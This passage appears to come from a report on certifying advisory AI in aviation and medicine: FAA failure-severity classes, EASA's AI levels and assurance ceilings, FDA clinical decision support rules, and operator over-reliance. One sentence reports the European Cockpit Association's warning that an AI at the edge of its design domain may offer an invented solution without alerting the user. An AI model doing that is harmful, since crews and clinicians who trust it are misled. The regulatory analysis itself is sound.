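# Certification of Advisory AI Systems in Safety-Critical Operation, and Operator Over-Reliance

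## Advisory systems, failure severity and assurance levels

An advisory system gives information or a recommendation to a person, who decides what to do and then does it. A cockpit traffic alert, for example, draws the pilot's attention to another aircraft, and the pilot looks for it and turns away if necessary. Hospital software may suggest a diagnosis, but a doctor still makes the diagnosis and orders the treatment. In the control room of a chemical plant, a program may recommend a valve setting that the operator can accept, change or ignore. Engineers have long built such systems from conventional software. They now also use machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules that someone wrote.

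Certification is the process by which a manufacturer shows a regulator that a product meets the safety rules. Regulators often set lower requirements for an advisory system than for one that acts by itself, reasoning that a competent person can catch bad advice before it causes harm. Researchers who study over-reliance ask how often that person does catch it. Regulators use terms for equipment failure and researchers use terms for human error, and a reader needs to know both.

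### Where advice ends and control begins

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) human factors design standard, defines automation as any function that a device performs independently and that a human used to perform. An advisory system is automation in this sense because it takes over some of the looking and thinking, though not the final action.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed a way to specify which parts of a task a machine has taken over. Their model divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In their model, each stage has its own scale from fully manual to fully automatic, so a machine can do nearly all of one stage and none of another. In a traffic alert system, for example, a receiver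 picks up the positions that other aircraft broadcast (acquisition), and a processor predicts whether any of their paths will conflict with the pilot's own (analysis). Some collision-avoidance equipment also recommends a climb or a descent (choice), which the pilot then carries out.

A system is advisory through the third stage and takes control at the fourth. This distinction depends only on who acts, not on how much thinking is left to the person. A screen of raw measurements is advisory, and so is a program that does all the analysis and recommends a single action for the operator to confirm with one click. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes finer distinctions in its *Concept Paper* on machine learning, where Level 1 is "assistance to human" and Level 2 is "human-AI teaming".

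The stages are more useful for classifying systems than for predicting how people will use them. In a published exchange with Kaber, a fellow human factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the outcome probably depends on more than how humans process information. They urged their field to spend less time on constrained artificial tasks.

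### How a safety assessment works

Aviation has a severity scale with numbers attached, so it is a good place to learn the method. In the United States, the governing rule for large airplanes is section 25.1309 of the airworthiness standards, and *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is the FAA's guidance on complying with it.

Engineers begin with a functional hazard assessment, in which they define the system, its boundaries and its intended functions, then consider what would happen if each function stopped working or worked incorrectly. The assessment can be fairly short even for complicated equipment. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction. Its software may be complex, but its potential failures are limited to false alerts, misleading information, and loss of the ability to predict.

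Each entry on the resulting list is a failure condition, meaning the effect of a fault on the airplane and the people in or near it. The engineers class each condition by severity, considering the airplane's safety margins, the crew's workload, the risk of injury, the phase of flight and the weather. The severity determines how often the condition can be tolerated. It also determines the assurance level, which is how rigorously the manufacturer must develop and check the component. The Air Current, an aviation trade publication, describes five levels, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, reproduce the industry chart that matches levels B, C and D to severity.

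| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerable frequency | Reference probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | None | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more crew workload | Probable | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more workload; possible injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
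| Hazardous | Large loss of margins; crew too burdened to be reliable; a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Each probability is an average over the whole life of an airplane type. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur by the total hours that all airplanes of the type will fly. For a fleet that flies ten million hours, 10⁻³ allows ten thousand occurrences, 10⁻⁵ allows a hundred, and 10⁻⁷ allows one. At 10⁻⁹, the condition has about a 1% chance of ever occurring.

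According to the FAA, the last of these figures dates from the 1960s, when the British authorities certifying Concorde took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of them came from the design of aircraft systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such causes together. Checking the sum of every hazard against this limit proved impractical, so the authorities assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The figure has not changed since, and the FAA defends it on the ground that this method, combined with fail-safe design, has achieved acceptable safety in service.

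Only part of the table binds the manufacturer. According to the FAA, the rule itself requires that major failure conditions be remote, hazardous ones extremely remote and catastrophic ones extremely improbable, and that no single failure cause a catastrophe. The rule states these requirements in words, and the numbers are guidelines for engineers who choose to calculate. A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The assurance levels come from industry standards that the FAA accepts as one way of complying, and an applicant may propose another. For minor failure conditions the calculation is optional, and the FAA regards current airplanes as meeting the figure of 10⁻³ because their makers follow common industry practice.

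Assurance levels and failure probabilities address different kinds of problems. A failure rate suits a part that wears out or breaks, whereas a mistake in a specification or a line of code is there from the start. For a simple device, tests can find such mistakes by covering everything it does. That is impossible or impractical for complex systems, so the FAA instead accepts a disciplined development process, which is stricter where a malfunction would have worse consequences. Durand and colleagues explain that under the main standard for airborne software, developers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, the tests of that code and the results. Developers can't do this for a machine-learning model, which may have millions of parameters, none of them derived from a requirement. Durand and colleagues propose to judge the model by its performance instead, estimating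 its probability of failure over the whole range of conditions in which it will operate.

The amount of assurance work therefore depends heavily on the severity class. For a minor failure condition, the FAA usually expects a hazard assessment and a documented appraisal of the design and its installation. For a hazardous or catastrophic one, it ordinarily expects a detailed safety analysis that uses both calculation and engineering judgment. This gives manufacturers an incentive to seek a minor rating when their product is hard to assure by conventional means.

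### Lost output and misleading output

One function can have failure conditions in different severity classes. For advisory systems, the important distinction is between missing and wrong advice. Misleading output is wrong advice that looks valid.

Terrain warning equipment, which alerts a crew about to fly a working airplane into the ground, shows the difference between losing an advisory function and being misled by it. The FAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS)* (2017), which sets minimum standards for the equipment, classifies an announced loss of function as a minor failure condition. The crew know that the warnings have gone and can take more care, much as pilots did before the equipment existed. In Classes A and B, the two more demanding equipment classes, false warnings, misleading information and unannounced loss of function are major failure conditions. If the equipment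 fails without a failure light, the crew may take its silence to mean that the terrain ahead is clear. Because the software level must match the severity of the failure condition, Class A and B equipment needs at least level C software, although announced loss alone would require only level D.

The gap can be wider for instruments that pilots depend on from moment to moment. The FAA's guidance on electronic cockpit displays, *AC 25-11B* (2014), gives example severity ratings for failures in displaying attitude, the airplane's pitch and roll. It rates the loss of all primary attitude displays as major to hazardous, since a standby instrument remains, but rates misleading attitude on both primary displays as catastrophic. The FAA describes misleading data as erroneous data that the crew cannot detect, or can detect only with difficulty, and that the analyst must treat as "assumed to be correct".

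However, wrong information is sometimes no worse than none. The FAA rates the loss of all vertical speed displays as major, and gives the same rating to misleading vertical speed displays for both pilots. These ratings are examples from earlier certifications, and each new design needs its own assessment. Designers can also turn a misleading reading into a lost one. If a monitor detects that a reading is wrong, the display can remove it or put an X through it. This works only for errors the monitor can detect.

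The same failure can also be rated differently depending on the setting. The FAA's draft standard *Avionics Supporting Automatic Dependent Surveillance* covers equipment that displays nearby traffic from the positions that aircraft broadcast. It classifies hazardously misleading traffic information as a major failure condition in the air and on the ground above 80 knots, but as a minor one on the ground at or below that speed. An announced loss of the function is minor throughout. For terrain warnings, the rating depends on the class of equipment. Misleading output is major in Classes A and B but minor in Class C, which the FAA's *TSO-C151c* (2012) describes as intended for voluntary installation on airplanes that the equipment mandates do not cover. The FAA does not explain the lower rating in the 2017 standard.

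### Over-reliance and its opposite

The assumption that someone will take a wrong reading to be correct introduces the concept of over-reliance, which means accepting or depending on a system's output more than its accuracy warrants. A doctor who accepts nearly every suggestion from a program may be relying on it sensibly if the program is nearly always right, but would be over-relying on it if the program were wrong in one case out of five.

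Automation complacency occurs when an operator monitors a system less than the task requires, and so misses its failures or notices them late. For example, a control-room operator might never check the tank gauge because the program has been right all month. Automation bias is the use of automated advice in place of searching for and weighing information. An operator shows this bias if they see that the gauge contradicts the program but follows the program anyway. The two can occur together, and an observer cannot always tell which has occurred.

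Researchers also divide the resulting errors into omission and commission errors. An omission error is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a pilot does not look outside because no traffic alert has sounded. A commission error is following wrong advice, often against other available evidence, as when the operator opens the valve despite a contrary gauge reading. These errors correspond to the failures that the FAA distinguishes from an announced loss of function. An alerting system that fails silently can lead to omission errors, and one that gives a wrong recommendation can lead to commission errors.

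The opposite of over-reliance is disuse, in which people ignore or switch off a system that would have helped them. False alarms are an obvious cause, because a pilot who has heard many of them has some reason to doubt the next warning. Disuse complicates any attempt to reduce over-reliance, since a person who distrusts all advice will reject good advice along with the bad.

### What the assessment assumes about the operator

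Safety assessments make assumptions about operators before anyone has measured what operators do. Under the FAA's definition, a minor failure condition involves only crew actions "that are well within their capabilities". The crew's ability to recognise and respond to a more serious failure can also lower its severity. Manufacturers must verify that the system indicates the failure, that the crew will recognise the indication, and that the crew can reasonably be expected to do what is needed in time. They should also consider what happens if the crew respond late or not at all, and they may not use crew action as a substitute for sound design.

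They do not have to supply a catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the operator detects and corrects before harm follows. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may treat the corrective action as satisfactorily accomplished, which in effect assumes a catch rate of 100%.

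A simple calculation, which is not part of the FAA's method, shows how much could depend on the operator catching wrong advice. If a system gives wrong advice *r* times per hour and the operator catches a share *c* of it, uncaught wrong advice occurs *r*(1 − *c*) times per hour. Suppose *r* is 10⁻³, the reference figure for a minor failure condition, but following the wrong advice would have a major effect, for which the reference figure is 10⁻⁵. The operator must then catch at least 99% of the errors. If the operator catches only 90%, harmful advice gets through at ten times the reference rate. Rating wrong advice as minor is therefore partly a prediction that operators will catch it, and the research on over-reliance bears on whether they will when the advice looks right.

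## How aviation authorities grade systems that advise pilots and controllers

Aviation authorities were grading advisory equipment by the severity of its possible failures long before anyone proposed building it with machine learning. The grades vary even among systems whose advice pilots act on. Authorities treat a program that calculates take-off speeds as capable of a minor failure condition at worst, but software that tells an airline crew to climb away from another aircraft must meet the second-strictest assurance level. EASA's guidance on machine learning keeps the grading by severity and adds a second scale for how much authority a system has relative to its user.

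### Conventional advisory equipment

An electronic flight bag is a tablet or similar computer that holds the charts, manuals and calculation tools crews once carried on paper. American and European rules divide its applications into two types. Type A applications, such as a viewer for the aircraft's certificates, have no safety effect if they fail. Type B applications can cause a minor failure condition at most, and they include navigation charts, weight and balance calculations, and take-off performance calculators. Neither type may replace equipment that the airworthiness rules require on board.

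The crew enter the airplane's weight, the runway, the wind and the temperature into a take-off calculator, which returns the thrust to set and the speed at which to raise the nose. If the weight they enter is far too low, the speed and thrust will be too low, and the airplane may strike its tail or run off the end of the runway. That is much worse than a minor effect, so the minor rating depends on the crew. Authorities expect operators to have procedures for cross-checking the figures and count on those procedures to catch a wrong figure before the airplane moves. The application usually needs no assurance level, because a portable device is not part of the certified airplane. The operator evaluates the software, and the authority approves its use.

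The FAA argues differently for equipment that owners are not required to carry. Under its 2016 policy on non-required safety-enhancing equipment, makers of traffic, terrain and weather advisories for small airplanes and helicopters can win approval with less evidence than usual, so long as a failure would do little harm. Full certification might make such equipment too expensive for light aircraft, leaving their pilots with no warning at all. The minor rating for Class C terrain warning equipment, which is also voluntary, fits this reasoning. However, the reasoning depends on pilots looking out of the window as carefully with the equipment as without it. A pilot who looks out less because the traffic display is blank could be worse off in some encounters than a pilot with no display.

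The traffic alert and collision avoidance system TCAS II, which large airliners must carry, gets much stricter treatment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, if one is about to come too close, issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb or descend. The system is still advisory because the pilot flies the manoeuvre. But airlines train their pilots to respond within about five seconds and to follow the advisory even if a controller has told them to do the opposite. In cloud, they may be unable to check the advisory. The FAA's standard for the equipment calls for Level B software in the collision avoidance logic, the level for hazardous failure conditions.

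The pilot acts in all three cases, but the cases differ in whether the pilot has the time and information to check the advice, and whether procedure leaves any freedom to reject it. A crew at the gate can work out the take-off figures twice. A crew that receives a resolution advisory can do little except obey, so the software has to be right because nobody will catch its mistakes. For voluntary equipment, the authorities also consider what the pilot would have without it.

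### EASA's scale of authority

EASA set out its scale for AI in full in Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. The scale builds on the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues, which run from acquiring information to carrying out an action, and adds a judgment about the user's authority over the system. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

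| AI level | What the system does | User's authority | Example or typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Supports the gathering or analysis of information | Full | Sorting incoming information, or predicting a value |
| 1B, human assistance | Supports the user's choice among options | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency for the pilot to accept or amend |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically under the user's direction | Full | Continuing an automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
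| 2B, collaboration | Makes and carries out some decisions under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot that shares tasks with a single human pilot |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts, with a person able to override for safety | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet whose supervisor can end a flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with nobody involved | Not applicable | None given |

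Advisory systems belong in Level 1. They are classed as 1B if they support a decision and as 1A otherwise. A display that predicts where another aircraft will be in two minutes is 1A, however much computation the prediction takes, while one that proposes a turn to avoid that aircraft is 1B. A 1B system may offer many options, a subset of those available, or a single suggestion that the user can accept or change.

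A manufacturer classifies the whole system by the highest AI level that any of its functions reaches, and should assume the higher level when in doubt. An autopilot may be more or less automatic in different phases of flight, but a system's AI level does not change during operation, because it determines which development objectives apply. EASA also warns manufacturers against dividing a system into very small functions, because almost any program does something automatically at that scale, and classifying on that basis would rate simple aids too high.

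The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 is less clear than the table suggests. In its overview of the scale, EASA says that the user carries out every action at Level 1. In its detailed guidance, it says that a Level 1 system may carry out some actions automatically and that this does not affect the classification. Yet it also places in Level 2A a system that automatically carries out a course of action chosen by the user. A manufacturer whose product enters a radio frequency after the pilot accepts it could find support for either level.

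A more basic limitation is that the scale grades the user's formal authority, not whether the user exercises it. The user has full authority at Levels 1A, 1B and 2A. A system's level is therefore the same whether a controller studies every suggestion and rejects a third of them or has accepted every suggestion for a year.

### Criticality and the initial ceiling

The second scale is the assurance level, which follows from the severity of the failure condition, as it does for conventional equipment. EASA describes the two scales as largely independent and notes that a Level 1A application "could be assessed as safety critical". For example, an attitude display driven by machine learning would have the lowest AI level because it would only present information, but it would need the strictest assurance level because the FAA's display guidance rates misleading attitude on both primary displays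 as catastrophic.

EASA would not accept such a display at present. It cites two reasons for an initial ceiling on criticality: the industry has little operating experience with EASA's guidance, and there is not yet an agreed way to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest assurance levels. The ceiling depends on whether the model learns from examples labelled with the right answer (supervised learning) or finds patterns in unlabelled examples (unsupervised learning). Methods for checking unsupervised models are less mature.

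Air traffic management has its own assurance scales, SWAL and AL, which EASA aligns with the airborne levels. The table combines that alignment with the ceiling.

| Airborne level | SWAL | AL | Initially acceptable for machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No |
| B | None | 2 | No |
| C | 2 | 3 | Airborne systems only, supervised learning |
| None | 3 | 4 | Supervised learning |
| D | 4 | 5 | Supervised and unsupervised learning |

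EASA's limit is one step lower for controllers' tools than for pilots' tools, because it accepts Level C for airborne equipment but does not accept the corresponding levels for controllers' tools, SWAL 2 and AL 3. For cockpit equipment, the limit allows supervised learning where a failure would be major or less severe. It would rule out a machine-learning version of the collision avoidance logic in TCAS II, which needs Level B even though its authority would rank no higher than 1B.

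EASA also forbids manufacturers to reduce the assurance level of items inside an AI constituent, its term for the part of a system that contains the model and the ordinary software around it. In conventional design, engineers can sometimes develop a component to a lower level if an independent component would contain its failure. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) recommend a related approach for machine learning. Where developers can give only weak assurance for a component, the rest of the system should compensate, for instance with a strongly assured guard that checks the component's output at runtime, or with a second component of a different design. EASA's rule prevents manufacturers from splitting up the AI constituent to justify less rigour for the model. EASA says it will revisit both the ceiling and this ban as experience accumulates.

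### How the two scales select objectives

Issue 2 is essentially a long list of objectives, and the two scales determine which of them a manufacturer has to meet. One of the list's four parts, the trustworthiness analysis, covers the system's purpose, safety, security and ethics, and every applicant must complete it in full. The other three cover AI assurance, human factors and the reduction of remaining risk, and the depth of work they require varies.

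Each objective has two markings. The first shows the AI levels it applies to, which may be all four (1A to 2B), 1B and above, 2A and above, or 2B alone. The second shows whether, at each assurance level, the applicant must satisfy the objective with independence, must satisfy it with no independence required, or may choose whether to satisfy it. In aviation practice, independence means that someone other than the developer does the checking. To work out what a product needs, an applicant discards the objectives that do not apply at its AI level, then looks up what the rest require at its assurance level.

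Suppose a company builds an AI level 1B system that suggests radio frequencies, and the safety assessment puts it at assurance level D. The objectives that begin at AI level 2A do not apply, because the system does not act, and some of the remaining objectives are optional at assurance level D. If the company later lets the system change frequency by itself, the AI level rises and more objectives apply, even if a wrong frequency is no more severe than before. If the system still only makes suggestions but is sold for a use in which a wrong suggestion would be major, the AI level stays at 1B and the assurance level rises to C. More of the same objectives then become mandatory or need independent checking.

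The AI assurance objectives replace the tracing of requirements to code, which does not work for a learned model, with what EASA calls learning assurance. The developer first defines the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the model is supposed to work, and sets quality requirements for data that represent it. The developer then divides the data into one set to train the model, one to guide choices during training, and one kept back to test the result. Another objective is to provide generalisation bounds, numerical limits on how much worse the model may perform on new data than on the data used to develop it. The model must be frozen at approval, and EASA's guidance does not cover systems that keep learning in service.

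Several of these objectives directly address misleading output. Developers must write requirements for monitoring whether the model is inside its design domain and for detecting input unlike the data it was designed for. Such a monitor can catch some misleading outputs and alert the user that the function is lost, as monitors in conventional cockpit displays do. EASA adds that some models can estimate the uncertainty of their outputs, and a monitor could use those estimates too. Neither method catches an error when the input is ordinary and the model's estimated uncertainty is low, so the user has to find it.

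EASA's general test is that an AI-based system should bring no more risk than an equivalent traditional one. Analysts do not assign a failure probability to conventional software, but machine-learning models behave statistically. EASA therefore asks applicants to set performance measures for the model, identify the sources of uncertainty and reduce their effects.

The assessment continues after approval. Applicants must decide in advance which data the system will record, and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods "to guarantee that design assumptions hold". The companies responsible then monitor events in service and correct any shortcomings. One such design assumption may be that controllers will catch wrong advice, so in principle a manufacturer could set a threshold for how often they must catch it and measure how often they do in operation. EASA does not specifically ask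 for that measurement in these objectives.

### The objective on over-reliance

Issue 2 deals with over-reliance in its ethics section. Objective ET-02 requires the applicant to ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance", emotional attachment, addictive behaviour or manipulation of the user. EASA considers a system unacceptable in aviation if it could create any of these.

No advisory system could meet this objective if it were taken literally, because any system that is usually right gives its user a reason to check it less. The rest of aviation safety accepts tolerable rates of failure and does not require the absence of risk. EASA makes the objective workable by defining over-reliance so that users may rely on a system as long as they can oversee it. The applicant's tests should therefore verify that they can.

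That test is much easier to pass. In a trial, a pilot who has been told to watch for errors and has the necessary instruments and time will probably show that oversight is possible. The trial will not show whether the same pilot becomes complacent after six months of correct advice. EASA's definition would count a complacent pilot's dependence as acceptable reliance, because the pilot is still able to monitor the system. ET-02 also does not set a minimum catch rate or specify how often the test should include wrong advice that looks right.

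Other objectives partly fill the gap. The applicant must list the intended users, state what training and skills it assumes they have, and describe how they will work with the system in normal and degraded conditions. It must also assess whether users could lose skills by using the system, and provide training and practice to preserve them. This last requirement matters for oversight because a controller who can no longer work out a conflict without the tool has no independent basis for doubting it. EASA expects these measures to be stricter at Level 2B than at 2A, so the effort required again rises with the system's authority.

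### From guidance to rules

The Concept Papers are guidance, and EASA describes the objectives in Issue 2 as neither definitive nor detailed. EASA can still make objectives binding on an applicant through a special condition, which it can impose when a product has features that the existing certification specifications do not address. It wrote one such condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), after receiving proposals to build neural networks into aircraft systems. EASA found that the specifications for small airplanes did not adequately cover explainability or the ethics assessment, and it required applicants to meet every applicable objective in Issue 1 of the Concept Paper. In its AI Roadmap of May 2023, EASA confirmed that it was already applying the papers to certification projects in this way.

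General rules are not yet in force, but EASA published draft specifications for trustworthy AI on 10 November 2025. The draft, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, is also EASA's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), it is meant to prepare for requirements on AI-based assistance (Level 1) and human-AI teaming (Level 2). EASA expects the detailed specifications to maintain the current level of safety and to benefit innovation and efficiency.

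The draft is deliberately general. It sets out for manufacturers what trustworthy AI requires, and a second proposal will connect those requirements to the rules for aircraft, airlines and air traffic services. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking task list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on pilot and controller licensing, air traffic services, ground equipment and aerodromes, along with all related certification specifications. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments on the first proposal closed in March 2026. On 10 September the agency's rulemaking system still showed the first proposal as awaiting responses to those comments, and EASA had not yet published the second.

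EASA described the draft's approach in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press. The draft classifies systems by level of authority and also considers safety impact when adjusting the assurance requirements. It keeps the main restrictions of Issue 2, since it limits criticality at first and excludes learning during operation. EASA says low-risk applications will be able to advance faster, while the most critical uses will face stronger safeguards.

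The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI systems on aircraft and in air traffic control should meet the same certification standards as any other system, and that the label "AI" does not justify less control or understanding. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers and cautions against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. It also warns that an AI system at the edge of its design domain may stop answering, or may offer an invented solution without alerting the user.

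Pilots and controllers will probably use AI as an adviser for some years before they work with it as a partner. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 or 3A system before 2035. If that forecast holds, early experience with the rules will come mainly from Level 1 systems, where a wrong output can do harm only if a person relies on it.

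EASA is also moving over-reliance from the ethics part of its framework to the human factors requirements. Waller's slides inviting comments on the 2025 proposal, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show this transfer and list ET-02 as an objective about human attachment. Human factors seems the better place for over-reliance, because human factors work in aviation normally involves watching representative users operate the equipment, whereas an ethics assessment is largely a review of questions by the applicant. In Issue 2, the human factors objectives already cover how the system explains its outputs and how users manage errors and failures. Whether the move leads to stronger evidence will depend on what applicants must measure under the final text.

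### Grading by reliance

In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, the last issue planned under its current roadmap, and invited comments until 12 August. It adds guidance on Level 3 systems, where the user may be remote or absent. Unlike Issue 2, it also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or stored knowledge.

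Three months later, in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in Kuala Lumpur, EASA (2026) wrote that the assurance effort should match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". This principle could matter more for advisory systems. Reliance is different from authority. A take-off calculator has no authority, since the crew may reject any figure it produces, but a crew with no other source for that figure relies on it completely.

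EASA applies the principle to tools that approved organisations use in their own work. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may not need qualification, the aviation term for formal evidence that a tool can be trusted. If people use the output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. For example, a maintenance planner who glances at an AI-generated schedule and finds it plausible has not verified it fully or independently. EASA's approach is stricter about human checking than the FAA's, which assumes that a crew will correct a recognisable failure.

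The same conference paper includes a Level 0, absent from the Issue 2 scale, for AI that gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or being linked to decisions. EASA also acknowledges that operators may trust a system too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. These are non-binding suggestions for discussion between regulators. If EASA carried the reliance principle into its rules for cockpit and control-room systems, however, an applicant would have to show how the user checks the advice and against what, and could no longer justify a lighter standard by the user's formal authority alone.

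### The American position and the missing standard

In its 2024 Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance, the FAA proposes to work within the existing certification system, whereas EASA has built a separate scale for AI. The FAA would start with lower-risk uses and apply the experience to more critical ones. The roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which is fixed before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA also urges engineers and regulators to treat AI as a tool and not describe it as a person, so that responsibility stays with the people who design and operate it.

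Under the American approach, an advisory system that uses machine learning goes through the same severity assessment as any other equipment. The assessment accounts for the user's role through its assumptions about what the crew will do. There is no second scale that adds objectives when a system recommends an option instead of displaying data. This is simpler and avoids arguments about whether a product is 1B or 2A, but it relies more on the severity rating, and therefore on the prediction that the crew will notice wrong advice.

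Both authorities need an agreed method for developing machine-learning components. Conventional airborne software has had one for decades, and manufacturers know what evidence they need at each level. EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American standards organisations, have been writing a counterpart for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, which will define a development life cycle for the parts of a system that contain a learned model. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* reports that it was still a draft in October 2026. EASA has said that progress on this standard, research and experience from certification projects will help it complete the accepted methods of compliance that its guidance still lacks. Until it has those methods for the highest assurance levels, one of its two reasons for the ceiling remains, and manufacturers will have to limit machine learning to functions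 whose failure the authorities rate as major or less.

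## How medical device law and the EU AI Act treat decision support

Aviation authorities start with how severe a failure would be, whereas American medical law starts with what the user can check. If a doctor can check the basis of a program's advice, and the program meets three other conditions, it is not legally a medical device and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it. European law regulates nearly all such programs and grades them by the harm that their advice could lead to. The EU AI Act will add a duty that directly addresses over-reliance.

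### The American exemption for advice that a clinician can check

Clinical decision support is software that helps health professionals to prevent, diagnose or treat disease. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and the agency explains how it reads the section in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet four criteria:

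1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory test equipment, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options, without replacing or directing the professional's judgment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, and the manufacturer does not intend them to rely primarily on it.

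The first two criteria, on input data, keep imaging software and heart monitors under regulation. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, but a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern. The third criterion, on recommendations, and the fourth, on review, matter more for over-reliance.

To meet the review criterion, the FDA recommends that manufacturers identify the intended users and patients, list the input data, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. In the agency's examples, a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs using the results of clinical studies is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient. A program that ranks depression treatments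 in the same way is a device because it does neither.

Another of the FDA's examples is a program that predicts cardiovascular risk from the patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for a hormone that the heart releases under strain. Suppose it predicts the risk of a heart attack over the next ten years. Its inputs are individual measurements that doctors already use, so it meets the criteria on input data. The recommendation criterion is harder to meet, because the FDA reads it as excluding a specific output or directive, and a risk figure is a single answer. However, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. The program can meet the review criterion if the manufacturer discloses the inputs and the supporting studies, because the doctor has time to look at them.

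If the program instead used the same inputs to predict the risk over the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. The agency thinks a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, so the program would fail the review criterion.

A heart attack in ten years may be as dangerous as one tomorrow, so severity does not explain the difference. Severity does limit the exemption somewhat, since it excludes software that would belong in the highest-risk class of devices, and the government can regulate an exempt function if it finds that serious harm to health is reasonably likely. Otherwise, advice about a fatal disease can be exempt as long as the doctor has the time and information to check it.

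### The 2022 guidance and the January 2026 revision

The ten-year program would have been a device under the FDA's earlier guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued in September 2022. At that time, the agency treated any risk score for a specific disease as a specific output, which failed the recommendation criterion. It argued that automation bias may be more likely when software offers a single answer instead of a list, because users are more likely to accept that answer without considering other information. It also held that software for time-critical decisions failed both the recommendation criterion and the review criterion.

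Critics objected that Congress had not written these conditions into the statute. In BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software as counter to intent*, regulatory lawyer Brad Thompson said the test for time-critical decisions was one of several additions that hampered developers and doctors. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the critics included the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee. The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026.

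| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the recommendation criterion | Tolerated if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met |
| A risk score | Always a specific output | Tolerated on the same terms in several examples |
| Automation bias | Explained under the recommendation criterion | Explained under the review criterion |
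| Time-critical decisions | Fail both criteria | Fail the review criterion |

Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental, while Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) described a significant shift in the FDA's approach to digital health. In the guidance, the FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from the recommendation criterion to the review criterion. It kept the definition word for word, along with the warning that automation bias increases when a decision is urgent. It deleted the argument that people are more likely to accept a single answer than one from a list.

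That deletion matters because the argument was the FDA's main reason for regulating single recommendations. The agency gives no new evidence that clinicians have become better at questioning them. Its only citation on automation bias is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on time-critical decision support. The FDA also uses "automation bias" more broadly than many researchers do, to cover over-reliance in general.

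The FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January 2026. According to its history note, this was a minor correction that deleted references to time-critical decision-making on two pages to match the 6 January update. The time test remains in the review criterion, so the correction did not exempt urgent decision support. In some examples, the agency still cites both criteria to explain why an urgent product, such as a sepsis alarm, is a device.

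The new tolerance for single recommendations is weaker in law than the exemption, since the FDA could withdraw it without asking Congress. It can also make a program's mistakes harder to catch. In one of the agency's examples, a program may show a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Whether the alternatives appear therefore depends partly on the program's own estimates, and if those are wrong, the doctor sees one diagnosis and no list that might raise a doubt.

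### Grading by influence and severity

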